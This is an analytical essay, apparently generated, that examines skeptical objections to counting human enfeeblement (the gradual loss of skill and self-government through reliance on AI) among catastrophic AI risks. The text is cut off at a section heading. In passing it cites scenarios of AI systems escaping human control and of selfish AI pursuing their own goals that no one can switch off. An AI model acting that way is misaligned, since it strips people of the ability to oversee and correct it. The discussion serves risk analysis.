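# Skeptical objections to counting human enfeeblement among catastrophic AI risks

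## What the enfeeblement claim says and what ranking it as catastrophic requires

In writing about AI risk, enfeeblement means a society's gradual loss of the skill, knowledge and will to run its own affairs because machines do the work. Nobody intends this loss. People hand over tasks one by one because machines do them faster or more cheaply, until no one is left who could take them back. Since 2019 a handful of authors have listed enfeeblement among the grave dangers of AI, alongside engineered pandemics, automated warfare and AI systems that escape human control. Skeptics doubt that it belongs in the same category as a pandemic. Whether they are right depends largely on which version of the claim they are assessing, because proponents do not all claim the same thing.

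### The main statements

The best-known version of the enfeeblement claim comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. His book *Human Compatible* (2019) is mainly about the problem of control, or how people can keep power over machines more capable than themselves. The final chapter discusses what could still go wrong if someone solved that problem. Villains might get around the safeguards, and if humanity survived that, it might still grow weak by entrusting more and more of its knowledge and skills to machines. Russell adds that the machines might advise against this and people might overrule them. On his account, then, enfeeblement could happen without any malfunction. Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, paraphrases him as saying that people would lose the know-how required to maintain their own civilization and end up as passengers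 on a cruise ship run by machines.

In a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers in pressing world problems, Russell said that nuclear war would be a disaster, as would wiping out the habitable biosphere through climate change, and that a human race that has lost its purpose "is another disaster". By his estimate, people have spent about a trillion person-years learning to be competent human beings (roughly ten years each, if a hundred billion people have ever lived), and they did so because everything would have fallen apart otherwise. Grades, accolades and Nobel prizes all reward learning, but in Russell's view they exist mostly because learning was useful. His warning is conditional, since he said that if learning were no longer useful, this whole system might decay "very rapidly unless we take steps to avoid it".

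Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, are more cautious. They list enfeeblement among eight "speculative" hazards that contribute to existential risk from AI, including weaponization, the erosion of people's ability to reason from good information, deceptive AI and power-seeking AI. On their definition, enfeeblement occurs when know-how erodes because people delegate more and more important functions to machines, until humanity can no longer govern itself and depends on the machines completely. In their sketch of how this would happen, organisations cede control to AI to keep up as the world speeds up. People become economically irrelevant, find it hard to get back into industries that AI has partly automated, and have few incentives to learn. Although the paper lists enfeeblement as a contributor to existential risk, it uses the mild word "undesirable" for the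 resulting world, in which there is less human flourishing and people have less control of the future.

A year later, the same two authors and Thomas Woodside used stronger language in a survey for a general audience. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts the dangers into four sources: malicious use, competitive races to deploy AI, accidents inside organisations, and AI systems that escape human control. It treats enfeeblement as a result of the competitive races. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside argue that companies that keep human workers lose to companies that replace them, that society's problems grow too fast and complicated for people to follow, and that more AI may be the only workable answer to problems AI has made worse. Eventually people delegate nearly all intellectual labour, and then physical labour too. They write that humanity in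 that state is not flourishing and "is no longer in effective control". In an illustrative story, people become so dependent that the process is "intractable to reverse", but the catastrophe comes one step later, when AI systems with selfish traits pursue their own goals and nobody can stop them.

The most detailed and most recent account is *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety. Grey and Segerie define enfeeblement as the gradual erosion of human capabilities and agency through overdependence on AI. They class it as a systemic risk, meaning one that comes from the way AI fits into society rather than from any single system behaving badly. They also call it accumulative, because it builds up gradually, unlike a decisive risk such as a sudden financial crash. They attribute the erosion mainly to disuse. Satellite navigation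 has diminished people's spatial reasoning, they write, and AI help with writing, analysis and decisions could likewise weaken those abilities, including the ability to notice when the AI's advice is bad. People who notice fewer errors then rely on AI more and practise less. Meanwhile, firms and public bodies automate hiring, lending, diagnosis and legal decisions, which removes the officials who once exercised judgement on other people's behalf. Eventually a society may have dismantled so much of what it needs to function without AI that going back is "practically impossible", even if everyone can see the danger.

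The four statements agree that the process is gradual and voluntary, and that each step makes sense to the person who takes it. They differ on what drives it. For Russell and for Hendrycks and his co-authors, it is mainly that people stop learning because they no longer have an incentive to. For Grey and Segerie, it is mostly atrophy. Evidence for one mechanism does not automatically support the other. For example, showing that people's skills fade when they rely on a machine does not show whether the next generation will bother to study.

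These four judgements are not independent. Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote two of them, and Grey and Segerie cite earlier work by Hendrycks when they describe how organisations automate. All of these writers illustrate the outcome with the film *WALL-E*, and Russell, in his interview, also used E. M. Forster's 1909 story "The Machine Stops". It is reasonable to illustrate a possible future with fiction, but it does show how little real evidence there was to point to. Neither Hendrycks and his co-authors nor Grey and Segerie attach a probability to enfeeblement in the passages where they define it.

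### One hospital, several kinds of loss

The word "enfeeblement" covers several things that can come apart. Consider a hospital whose doctors use AI to read scans.

Suppose a radiologist with fifteen years' experience gets into the habit of looking at the software's marks on a scan before she looks at the scan itself. This is cognitive offloading, the use of an external aid to reduce the mental work of a task, and it begins before she has lost any skill. If after some years she reads scans less well without the software than she used to, that is deskilling, the decline through lack of practice of a skill a person already had.

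Her trainee never acquired the skill. Radiologists learn by reading easy scans, and the software did those, so he has never read a few thousand scans on his own. She might recover her skill with some months of practice, but someone would have to teach him from the start, and there will be fewer people to do that as she and her generation retire.

Now suppose the hospital, pleased with the software, cuts its radiology staff by half. If the system goes down, patients wait, and some of them come to harm. The hospital has become dependent. It would be so even if every remaining radiologist were as sharp as ever, because there are too few of them. (Hospitals already depend on electricity in this way, and no doctor has lost any skill on that account.)

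Loss of control is a separate problem. Suppose the vendor changes the threshold at which the software flags a shadow as suspicious. If no one at the hospital can tell whether the change was an improvement, or if they can tell but can't refuse it, perhaps because the contract was badly drafted, then the hospital no longer decides how it diagnoses its patients.

Proponents use "enfeeblement" to mean all of this happening at once in hospitals, courts, power companies and ministries, while people also no longer much want to run things themselves. The claim is about a whole society, and the scale changes the problem. A hospital that has lost the staff who can read scans can hire replacements from the next city, but proponents worry about a case in which no city has any to hire.

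Proponents move quickly between these losses. Hendrycks and colleagues go from lost know-how to complete dependence to the absence of effective control in two sentences. Each loss might well lead to the next, but each step needs its own argument, as the hospital example shows.

### What counts as catastrophic

In this literature, a catastrophic risk usually means a risk of severe harm to whole societies or the world. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Hendrycks and colleagues describe existential risks as catastrophes from which humanity could not recover, including extinction and a permanent dystopian society.

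Grey and Segerie distinguish catastrophic from existential risks more sharply. They call a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population (about 800 million people today) over a wide area but recovery remains possible. Their historical examples are the Black Death and the 1918 influenza. A risk is existential, in their terms, if humanity could never recover its full potential.

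The tenth-of-humanity threshold measures how many people are affected, and enfeeblement passes it easily. If satellite navigation weakens people's sense of direction, it has probably done so to a great many people already, and nobody calls that a catastrophe. A grid by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which Grey and Segerie reproduce, separates how many people a harm affects from how badly it affects each of them. The scope axis runs from a single person to all future generations. The severity axis runs from imperceptible through endurable to crushing, where "crushing" means death or a permanent and drastic fall in the quality of life. Enfeeblement would sit near the top of the scope axis, and most of the disagreement is over whether it would be endurable or crushing.

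The other difficulty is that Grey and Segerie define catastrophic risks as the ones that allow recovery, but also say that enfeeblement may reach a point where reversal is practically impossible. Strictly, an enfeeblement that will never be reversed is not catastrophic in their sense. It is either existential or, if the people living in it lead good lives and lose little that they or their descendants would want, much milder than a catastrophe. They don't assign enfeeblement to a level in their passage on it. This is perhaps only loose drafting, but it means that a proponent has to choose between calling enfeeblement catastrophic, which requires showing very severe harm but is compatible with a slow recovery, and calling it existential, which requires showing that the loss is permanent.

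### The argument in four premises

None of these authors sets the case out step by step. Put together from what they do say, it runs roughly like this:

1. Using AI for a task erodes the skill of the people who would otherwise do it, or keeps them from ever acquiring it.
2. The erosion reaches capacities that a society needs in order to maintain, oversee and govern itself.
3. People cannot undo the loss in time, that is, before it does its damage.
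4. The result is as bad as the other catastrophes on the list.

If all four hold, enfeeblement belongs beside pandemics and loss of control.

The proponents support the premises very unevenly, giving the most support to premise 1 through the example of navigation and the argument from incentives. Premise 2 is an extrapolation. If AI takes over nearly all intellectual work, they argue, it will also run power grids and ministries, and the people who understood those systems will end up like the radiologists. This inference is only as strong as the assumption it starts from. It also leaves out the possibility that a society might deliberately keep a few thousand specialists in practice, as it does with soldiers in peacetime.

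Support for premise 3 comes from Hendrycks and Mazeika's remark that displaced workers may find it hard to re-enter automated industries, and from assertions that dependence becomes intractable or practically impossible to reverse. The proponents seem to mean that recovery would take too much time or too many resources for anyone to undertake, not that it would fail if people really tried. Russell makes a weaker claim in his interview, where he describes a rapid decay that people could still take steps to avoid. Support for premise 4 comes from Russell's comparison with nuclear war and climate change, and from the idea that if humanity no longer controls its affairs, it has lost something very large whether or not anyone is suffering.

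Because the conclusion needs all four premises, moderate doubt about each adds up. For illustration, a reader who gives every premise a 70 percent chance, assuming the ones before it, should give the conclusion about 24 percent. At 50 percent each, the conclusion gets about 6 percent. Even that would not take enfeeblement off the list, because a risk can be improbable and still belong on a list of catastrophic risks. Hendrycks and Mazeika note that some estimates of existential risk from AI as a whole are in the single digits over the next century, and they think that is enough to justify taking the subject seriously. So a skeptic who wants to remove enfeeblement from the list needs to show that some premise is very unlikely, that no good reason supports it, or that the outcome would not be that bad even if it came.

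### Where the objections strike

Skeptics have four main objections available, and they do not all strike at the same place.

The objection that the evidence is thin applies to premises 1 and 2. A skeptic can challenge premise 1 by asking how large and how lasting the measured losses of skill are. The objection is stronger against premise 2, because one can infer very little about whether a country could still run its water supply from a finding about individuals doing tasks with and without a machine.

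The complaint that people who warn of enfeeblement are passing moral judgement on how others live is an objection to premise 4. Suppose everyone in the enfeebled society is safe, healthy and content. Calling their condition a catastrophe seems to require perfectionism, the ethical view that some ways of living or of developing one's abilities are better than others, whatever people prefer. Russell invites the complaint when he describes the disaster as a loss of purpose, and so do Hendrycks and colleagues when they say that humanity would not be flourishing. The complaint applies less to the phrase about effective control, because people who don't care about self-improvement may still care who controls their access to food.

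Skeptics who object that nothing would make the loss irreversible are disputing premise 3. People relearn things, and they have strong reasons to relearn whatever they turn out to need. If that is right, we should expect at worst a painful period of retraining, even if the first two premises are true. How painful it would be depends on what fails in the meantime and who still remembers how to fix it.

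Unlike objections to specific premises, the charge of technology panic doesn't depend on identifying a false premise. A technology panic is a recurring pattern of public alarm about a new technology that outruns the evidence of harm. The skeptic says that the enfeeblement argument resembles earlier arguments that proved mistaken, so we should trust it less even if we can't say where it goes wrong. This objection applies to the argument as a whole, so it can lower the probability of every premise at once. But a proponent can answer it without defending any particular premise, by showing that the earlier cases differ from this one in a way that matters.

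None of the four objections, even if it succeeds, shows that enfeeblement is harmless. The claim that enfeeblement is not a catastrophe is much easier to defend than the claim that it does no harm. In the hospital example, one can believe that the radiologist has lost some of her skill, that the trainee never developed it, and that some patients will die as a result, and still think medical boards and training requirements should deal with the problem. Many serious harms are like this. Someone who holds this view disagrees with Russell about premise 3 or 4 but may fully agree with him about what medical schools should do.

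An intermediate position is that enfeeblement is a risk factor, a condition that makes other catastrophes more likely or worse without being one itself. Hendrycks and Mazeika offer a rough formula for the risk from a given hazard, though they do not apply it to enfeeblement. They multiply the hazard by people's exposure and vulnerability to it, then divide by their ability to cope. (The multiplication signs only indicate that the factors interact.) A society that has forgotten how to run itself is less able to cope, so a pandemic or a rogue AI system threatens it more than before. In the 2023 story about the autonomous economy, for example, AI systems do the killing, and enfeeblement means that no one can switch them off. If enfeeblement is a risk factor, premise 4 could be false and enfeeblement could still be well worth preventing. A similar question arises about whether gradual disempowerment,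 the broader idea that people may lose influence over their institutions step by step as AI replaces them, is a catastrophe itself or a risk factor for others.

Few authors have argued explicitly against the enfeeblement claim. Rousse criticises Russell directly, but he accepts the danger and objects that Russell has misidentified what is most at risk. Most of the skeptical case must be borrowed from related disputes about earlier alarms over technology, what short experiments on learners can show, paternalism, and how societies lose and regain techniques. The people who made those arguments were mostly not thinking of AI catastrophes, and some of them might not want their arguments used this way. A proponent can fairly ask whether any borrowed objection still works when machines can do nearly all intellectual labour, which is the case Hendrycks and colleagues have in mind.

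## The objection that enfeeblement is an old technology panic

For more than two thousand years, people have warned that new technologies would weaken the human mind, first writing, then print, novels, radio, calculators and the internet. Skeptics argue that each time the technology spread anyway, people went on thinking perfectly well, and the warning came to look quaint. Because the warning about enfeeblement sounds much the same, they conclude that it is probably wrong too.

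The objection works only if the earlier warnings were false and AI is relevantly similar to the devices they were about. People who make the objection tend to focus on how similar the warnings sound, which nobody disputes.

### Thamus and his successors

The oldest item on the list comes from Plato's *Phaedrus*, in which Socrates tells a story about Theuth, the Egyptian god who invented writing. Theuth promises King Thamus that writing will make the Egyptians wiser and improve their memories. Thamus replies that learners will stop practising their memory because they will trust marks outside themselves, so Theuth has invented "an elixir not of memory, but of reminding". He adds that they will read a great deal without instruction, and so will seem to know many things while remaining mostly ignorant.

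Thamus predicts that an unused ability will wither and that people will mistake access to knowledge for understanding. Writers on enfeeblement make both predictions about AI. Socrates adds a complaint that people quote less often, which is that a written text cannot answer questions and only repeats the same words to every reader. A chatbot can answer questions, which is some reason to doubt that the case of AI is the same as that of writing. This may also make Thamus's second worry worse, since a reader who can ask follow-up questions will feel they have learned even more.

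Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, give a careful recent version of the historical argument. They aim it at an economic model in which AI erodes humanity's shared knowledge, so it applies to enfeeblement only by extension. In their account, writing extended memory by moving part of it outside the head, printing spread knowledge to far more people, and the calculator raised the level of the work mathematicians have to do. They treat the run of failed predictions as a base rate for how often such warnings come true. They think this should lower anyone's starting estimate for the next warning, but they do not claim that it settles the matter. They cite no measurements of how these technologies affected people's abilities.

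The preprint *Avoiding Irrelevance*, a critique of how psychologists study technology, states more bluntly that once a technology reaches mass adoption, early concerns turn out to be "overinflated and then inaccurate". Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, traces a sequence of wonder, fear and legislation from Gutenberg's press to ChatGPT, and concludes that courts applying general law can mostly handle AI without new statutes. His remedy would not obviously cover enfeeblement, because general law gives people redress when somebody injures them, and on the proponents' account enfeeblement happens without anyone injuring anyone.

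### Why people take fright

The sociologist Stanley Cohen supplied much of the vocabulary for this debate in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), a study of the British reaction to two youth subcultures, the mods and the rockers. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, summarise his account. A moral panic starts with a fairly minor incident that the press exaggerates. Public figures condemn the culprits as a threat to society's values, experts offer diagnoses, and the authorities respond with punishments, surveillance or new laws, which often outlast the panic. The culprits, or "folk devils", usually belong to a marginal group, and blaming them lets everyone else avoid examining the real cause of the anxiety.

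Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, adapted the idea to media and devices. She opens with Mary Preston, an American paediatrician who studied hundreds of children and concluded in 1941 that more than half of them were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. Preston compared the habit to a chronic alcoholic's drinking. Her warning came just after radio had spread rapidly, with the number of sets Americans owned growing from 1.5 million in 1923 to 44 million by 1940. Orben remarks that many parents today would be delighted to find a child absorbed in a radio play.

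Orben's cycle has four stages. First, a society begins to worry about a new technology, partly because people assume that technology drives social change and that they can do little to steer it. Second, politicians gain from voicing the worry but leave scientists to find the answers. Third, the scientists have no theory they can carry over from the last technology, so they start again with the crudest question, whether the device as a whole harms children as a whole. Fourth, before they get much further, a newer technology appears and public attention moves to it.

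The skeptic is right that if people fear almost any technology that spreads fast enough, the number of people who fear AI is poor evidence that it is dangerous. But this doesn't refute Russell's argument about incentives to learn, because explaining why people are afraid doesn't show that any of his premises are false.

Orben's account also poses a problem for the skeptic. In the cases she reviews, most panics faded because a newer technology drew the concern away, and evidence never calmed the public. So we can learn very little about what radio did from the fact that nobody worries about it now. Orben also warns that the past often differs too much from the future to predict what a new technology will do, and she thinks people will eventually invent genuinely harmful ones. More recently, she and a co-author argued in *Science*, as the University of Cambridge reported, that research on digital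 harms moves too slowly to let governments hold technology companies to account.

Most of Orben's cases concern health or behavior rather than competence. Preston feared that radio made children nervous and ill. In the 1950s, the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for maladjustment in children, and television's critics blamed it for teenage violence. We can learn something about how alarms arise from a mistaken forecast about delinquency, but not much about whether people lose skills they stop using. Moral panics are also usually about other people. Orben cites the observation that the critics in these episodes think of themselves as "interestingly immune" to the harm, whereas Russell, Hendrycks and the rest describe a harm that would affect everyone, including themselves.

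Luccioni and LaCroix do think that alarm about AI is a moral panic, but an inverted one. In Cohen's cases, outsiders denounced a weak group. Here the people sounding the alarm include the executives and chief scientists of the leading AI companies, and Luccioni and LaCroix argue that anyone who proclaims that a product could destroy civilisation is also advertising how powerful it is. This is a reading of motives, and it fits enfeeblement less well than it fits rogue superintelligence. None of the main statements of the enfeeblement claim came from an AI company, and the prospect of helpless customers makes an odd sales pitch. (The assumption behind it, that AI will soon do nearly all intellectual work, is of course a very flattering one.)

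### What happened to the skills

The fear of calculators comes closest to being a false alarm about a mental skill. *Educators Adding Up Benefits of Calculators* (Los Angeles Times, 1987) described parents and teachers who feared that children would depend on the machines so much that they would never really learn to add. By then, somewhere between a fifth and a half of American elementary classes used calculators to some extent. Researchers had been studying the question for years. Barton, a mathematician who reviewed the literature, notes that Marilyn Suydam had located 75 studies from the late 1960s and the 1970s alone.

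Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart published a meta-analysis of 79 studies of calculator use in 1986. They found that average pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons kept their pencil-and-paper skills, and often improved them, in every grade except the fourth. In that grade, when children are nine or ten, sustained use seemed to hinder basic skills. Aimee Ellington's 2003 meta-analysis of 54 studies found gains in calculation and problem solving when pupils had calculators in both lessons and tests. When the tests excluded calculators, the results were mixed, but she found no harm.

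The *Maths Evidence Review*, published in 2018 by the Education Endowment Foundation, an English charity, reached much the same view and rated the evidence as strong. It concluded that calculators do not generally hinder arithmetic and have a small positive effect on problem solving, but it advised against daily use in primary school. When teachers combined calculators with mental methods, pupils became better at arithmetic in general and were likely to use calculators less.

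This is good evidence against the fear that people won't learn to do a task if a machine can do it for them, but only when somebody still makes them learn it. The studies mostly compare lessons that include calculators with lessons that don't, and the children went on being taught arithmetic in both. The studies also don't show whether people lose skills they already have, such as whether an accountant can still do long division after thirty years of using spreadsheets.

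The internet brought a fear about memory. In "Google Effects on Memory" (2011), Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner reported four experiments. In one, participants typed forty trivia statements into a computer, half believing it would save the statements and half believing it would erase them. Those who expected erasure later recalled more. In another, participants who had just faced hard trivia questions were slower to name the colour of words such as "Google", which the researchers took as a sign that not knowing something makes people think of computers.

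The colour-naming result has not held up. Colin Camerer and colleagues (2018) tried to repeat 21 social-science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, mostly with much larger samples, and this was one of the eight that failed. Sparrow objected to details of their design, but Guido Hesselmann (2020) ran a version closer to the original and still found no conclusive evidence of the effect. The saving experiment has held up better. Julia Schooler and Benjamin Storm (2021) found that people remember saved information less well than deleted information if they have reason to think the saving is reliable.

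People do seem to memorise less when they trust a machine to keep things for them. This cognitive offloading falls short of deskilling, because a participant who didn't memorise a fact about ostriches could have done so if the computer had been broken. To show that the internet weakens memory itself, researchers would have to find that heavy users remember less even when they are trying to remember and nothing is being saved.

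The warning looks most nearly right for satellite navigation. Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot (2020) asked 50 regular drivers how much they had used GPS over their lives and tested them on finding their way through virtual environments without it. The heavier users had worse spatial memory. Three years later the researchers retested 13 of the drivers, and those who had used GPS more in the meantime had declined more steeply. Dahmani and Bohbot also checked whether people with a poor sense of direction simply rely on GPS more, and found that the heavier users did not think their sense of direction was bad. That makes this explanation less likely, but people are not always good judges of their own ability, and 13 people is a very small sample for a claim about change over time.

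Even if the finding is right and an enormous number of people have lost some of a real ability, hardly any of them want it back. If their phone dies, they follow the signs, ask someone, or arrive late.

Thamus may have been right in the same way. Oral poets performed epics thousands of lines long without a text, and few readers today could do the same. No one measured Greek memories before and after the alphabet, so we can't know how far people lost the ability and how far they just stopped trying. But when Kallel and El Louadi write that people "externalize" memory in writing, they more or less grant Thamus's first prediction. He was wrong to think that the loss would make people worse off.

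Past warnings therefore failed in two different ways. Some predicted a loss that mostly did not come, as with calculators, while others predicted a loss that probably did come but that people found they could live with. A skeptic who simply calls both kinds of warning wrong misses that they bear on different claims. The calculator studies are evidence against the premise that using a machine erodes skill. The GPS study offers some support for that premise, and some evidence against the idea that the erosion is a disaster.

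The skeptic's better evidence is probably the skill losses that proved tolerable, because we can ask what made them so. Losing navigation skills to GPS is tolerable because GPS works nearly all the time, a driver can see when it has sent her into a field, and surveyors, pilots and satellite engineers still understand navigation very well. If AI weakens people's ability to notice its mistakes, as Grey and Segerie fear, the second condition fails and the GPS example no longer reassures us about AI.

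Kallel and El Louadi say that adaptive responses by institutions and individuals falsified the earlier predictions. But if people avoided a harm because they heard a warning and changed the curriculum, the warning was hardly a mistake. Russell's warning is of this kind, since he says that learning will decay unless people take steps. A record of successful adaptation is a reason to expect people to adapt again, but it doesn't justify ignoring those who tell them to.

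### Putting a number on the record

Suppose, generously, that every precedent was harmless. How much reassurance should that give? Laplace's rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the eighteenth century, gives a rough idea. If something has happened $s$ times in $n$ trials, the rule puts the probability that it happens next time at

$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}.$$

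The following calculation is an illustration, not an estimate. People have feared writing, print, novels, the telephone, radio, film, comics, television, calculators and the internet. None of these ten technologies did the grave harm to minds that its critics predicted, so $s=0$ and $n=10$, and the probability of grave harm from the eleventh is 1/12, or about 8 percent. With a hundred harmless precedents, the probability would be 1/102, or about 1 percent.

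An eight percent risk is high, and few people would board an aircraft with that chance of crashing. If the skeptic had no other argument, enfeeblement would stay on the list of catastrophic AI risks.

It isn't the whole case, because Laplace's rule starts from near-total ignorance. It treats every possible underlying frequency of harm, from never to always, as equally likely before any evidence. With no precedents it therefore gives 1/2, as if we had already seen one harmful technology and one harmless one. A skeptic can fairly say that nobody should begin by thinking that a new invention has an even chance of ruining people's minds, let alone a whole society's ability to govern itself. Suppose she starts at 5 percent and, like Laplace, gives her starting estimate the weight of only two cases. That is equivalent to having seen 0.1 harmful cases and 1.9 harmless ones, so after ten harmless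 precedents her estimate is 0.1/12, or about 0.8 percent. The precedents reduce her estimate and the rule's by the same factor of six, so most of the difference between the two comes from the starting point.

The count is also open to dispute. If we keep only the warnings about losing a mental skill, we are left with something like writing, calculators, search engines and GPS. Four harmless cases give 1/6, or about 17 percent, but only if we count the GPS result as harmless.

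People also tend to assemble the list from warnings that now look silly. In the 1920s the physiologist Yandell Henderson and other scientists warned that lead in petrol would poison the public. Companies still sold leaded petrol for decades, and later researchers linked lead exposure to lower intelligence in children. People leave this episode off lists of technology panics because the warning was right. If we add it to the original ten, the rule gives 2/13, or about 15 percent. A skeptic could fairly object that lead belongs in a different class because it damages the brain chemically, whereas AI would have to work through disuse. But proponents make the same kind of objection when they say AI belongs in a different class from radio.

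The rule's most important assumption is that the cases are alike, in the sense that one unknown frequency governs all of them. Laplace himself applied the rule to the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, then remarked that anyone who understands why it rises should be far more confident than the rule allows. Knowing how something works can also justify a less confident estimate than the count of past cases suggests. Someone might give even odds that AI is the same sort of thing as the earlier technologies, use the rule to estimate the risk if it is, and put the risk at 20 percent if it is not. Their overall estimate would be about 14 percent, and roughly 10 of those 14 points would come from the possibility that AI is different, where the precedents have no bearing.

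### Whether AI is a different kind of tool

Proponents reply that AI differs from earlier tools because it can do the thinking itself. Writing stores thoughts, printing copies them, and a calculator handles one narrow operation, but a person still has to do the rest. Kallel and El Louadi accept this distinction, describing agentic AI, meaning AI that carries out tasks with little supervision, as "the first to offer a substitute for the inferential step itself". *AI as Part of Self* (Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou, 2026) similarly argues that earlier tools supported separate mental functions and left people responsible for interpreting and checking the results, whereas generative AI produces explanations, weighs evidence, compares options and recommends what to do. People who habitually defer to it may lose the ability to evaluate claims, which they need in order to notice errors.

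This distinction is too sharp as stated. A calculator makes an inference when it works out 347 × 29, since it has no stored answer to look up. It therefore already replaced the inferential step, in one small domain where the answer is either right or wrong. AI covers much more. It can work out the answer, choose the method, suggest which question to ask and assess the result, in law as well as in arithmetic. That difference in breadth can still be very important. But because the difference is one of breadth, the calculator studies are relevant evidence, though they come from a much smaller and tidier case.

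The most ambitious response to the proponents denies that it matters where the inference takes place. In "The Extended Mind" (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers describe two people going to the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he always carries. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so if she believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it, he believed it before he looked it up. Their argument relies on the parity principle, which says that if we would count a process as thinking if it happened inside the head, we should also count it as thinking when it happens outside.

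The principle covers mental processing as well as storage. One of Clark and Chalmers's first examples is a computer game in which players fit falling shapes into slots and can rotate a shape on the screen instead of in their heads. On this view, people who warn of enfeeblement are measuring the wrong thing. They test the driver without her phone, when the competence that counts belongs to the driver and the phone together, which navigate better than drivers ever have.

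Clark applied the idea to chatbots in "Extending Minds with Generative AI" (2025). He argues that it is human nature to build hybrid thinking systems from brains and whatever other resources are available, and that generative AI is another such resource. He cites research showing that human players of the board game Go began to make more novel moves after AI programs surpassed them. The players seem to have learned from the programs in ways that went beyond copying them. Clark does not expect every partnership to turn out well, and he wants people to learn better habits about what to trust and when.

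The Go result is encouraging, but professional players had good reason to keep practising, since they still play their matches unaided. By contrast, proponents expect office workers to let AI do their work for them.

The extended mind argument also supports the skeptic less than it seems to. For Otto's notebook to count as part of his mind, Clark and Chalmers require that it be reliably available, easy to consult, and automatically trusted. They also consider requiring that he endorsed its contents earlier, which he did when he wrote them down. A chatbot's answer is new to its reader, so she has not endorsed it earlier. If she accepts it automatically, she meets the trust condition, but only through the uncritical deference that worries Gutoreva and colleagues. If she checks it first, she needs the skill that proponents say she will lose. Ownership also matters, because a vendor can change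 overnight what a chatbot tells millions of people, and nobody else had that kind of control over Otto's notebook.

Clark and Chalmers noted that if the mind extends into the environment, interfering with someone's environment can be as serious as interfering with the person. A society that has extended its mind into a few companies' data centres has not become stupid, on their view, but it has given those companies a great deal of power over how it thinks and made its thinking vulnerable to outages. Gutoreva and colleagues, who build on the same tradition, conclude that the danger lies in delegating without structure rather than in losing skills as such. That seems sensible, but their argument is conceptual and they did not test it with an experiment. Experiments on AI users bear on the question more directly than any precedent can.

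The skeptic needs a case in which a whole society permanently gave up a wide range of abilities without catastrophe. The division of labour may come closest. Most people in rich countries cannot grow their own food, set a bone or mend a boiler, though a fair number of their ancestors could do at least one of these. The loss is large and lasting, and nobody calls it a catastrophe. It is a far better precedent than the fuss about comic books. But these skills moved to other people, whom we can question, sue, retrain or replace, whereas in the proponents' scenario they move to machines and eventually no person has them.

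No episode on the historical list tests a scenario in which machines do nearly all intellectual work. This doesn't favour the proponents either, since they cannot point to a society that was ruined this way. The record makes it very hard to argue from drivers who can't read a map to the decline of civilisation, because people have lost comparable abilities before and continued to live normally. It has much less force against an argument that starts from machines doing nearly all intellectual work, and a skeptic of that argument has to say which premise is false.

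## The objection that the evidence is thin, tested on studies of individuals

A skeptic might first dispute premise 1, that using AI erodes people's skills or keeps them from acquiring any. When Russell and Hendrycks first wrote about enfeeblement, hardly anyone had tested this with AI. Researchers have since run experiments with school pupils, programmers, doctors and customer-support staff.

People who call this evidence thin are mostly criticising particular studies, and they rarely mention enfeeblement. Some of them also worry about AI's effect on learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), which argues for better ways of tracking what people learn, concedes that current evidence does not prove that AI is eroding learning at scale. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) go further and present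 their experiments as cognitive evidence for gradual disempowerment, a claim close to the enfeeblement argument.

The evidence is thin partly because few AI researchers have looked for it. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) ran a keyword search of titles and abstracts from the leading AI conferences and found no papers about deskilling. In 2025, about 10 papers out of 18,000 dealt with any threat to users' thinking or mental health. Psychologists and education researchers publish elsewhere, so these counts overstate the neglect, but a skeptic can't treat the shortage of findings as evidence that AI is harmless.

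### Why people do worse without the machine

Suppose a woman who has written her French letters with a translation program for a year has to write one without it, and the letter is bad. This may be a withdrawal effect, a drop in performance just after someone loses an aid. Perhaps she kept looking for the missing help, got impatient and stopped early, and would write as well as ever by next week. Or her French may have got worse, which would be deskilling, as with the radiologist in the hospital example. Or, like the radiologist's trainee, she may never have acquired the skill. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* describes this last problem among junior programmers.

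We can't tell from her letter which of these happened. To detect deskilling, we would need to test her before she started using the program and again after she had stopped and any awkwardness had passed, and compare her with people who had kept writing unaided. To detect a failure to learn, we would need beginners, some of whom learned without the program. Here too a delayed test is better, because a gap seen five minutes after the aid is removed may close within a week.

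Many studies report a comparison of changes. If a group with AI scores $A_1$ before and $A_2$ after, and a group without AI scores $C_1$ and $C_2$, the effect is

$$D = (A_2 - A_1) - (C_2 - C_1).$$

A negative $D$ does not mean that anyone lost a skill. The AI group may have improved, only by less.

This happened in a small trial by Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), reported in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*. They asked 124 American graduates to put six objects in order using five clues. Everyone worked alone for about eight minutes, then for twenty minutes with or without help, then alone again. The help was a button that revealed the correct position of one randomly chosen object. Between the two solo rounds, people who had no help improved by 1.95 correct objects per minute, and people who could get help for a small deduction of points improved by 1.32. So $D$ is −0.63,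 though both groups got better.

The difference is also statistically weak, only just passing a lenient one-sided test at the 10 percent level. In the final round the groups were equally accurate, but those who had been offered cheap help took about 112 seconds per puzzle, against 92 for those offered none. Wu and colleagues put more weight on their finding that people who asked for help did worse afterwards than people who didn't. But participants decided for themselves whether to ask, and weaker solvers probably ask more. To account for this, the researchers built a statistical model that estimates each person's starting ability. In the model, the share of time people spent thinking before they asked predicted how much they improved, but the number of requests did not. This result makes sense, but it is still a correlation. The help button is also a poor stand-in for a chatbot, because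 it reveals one answer and explains nothing.

### A quarter of an hour with fractions

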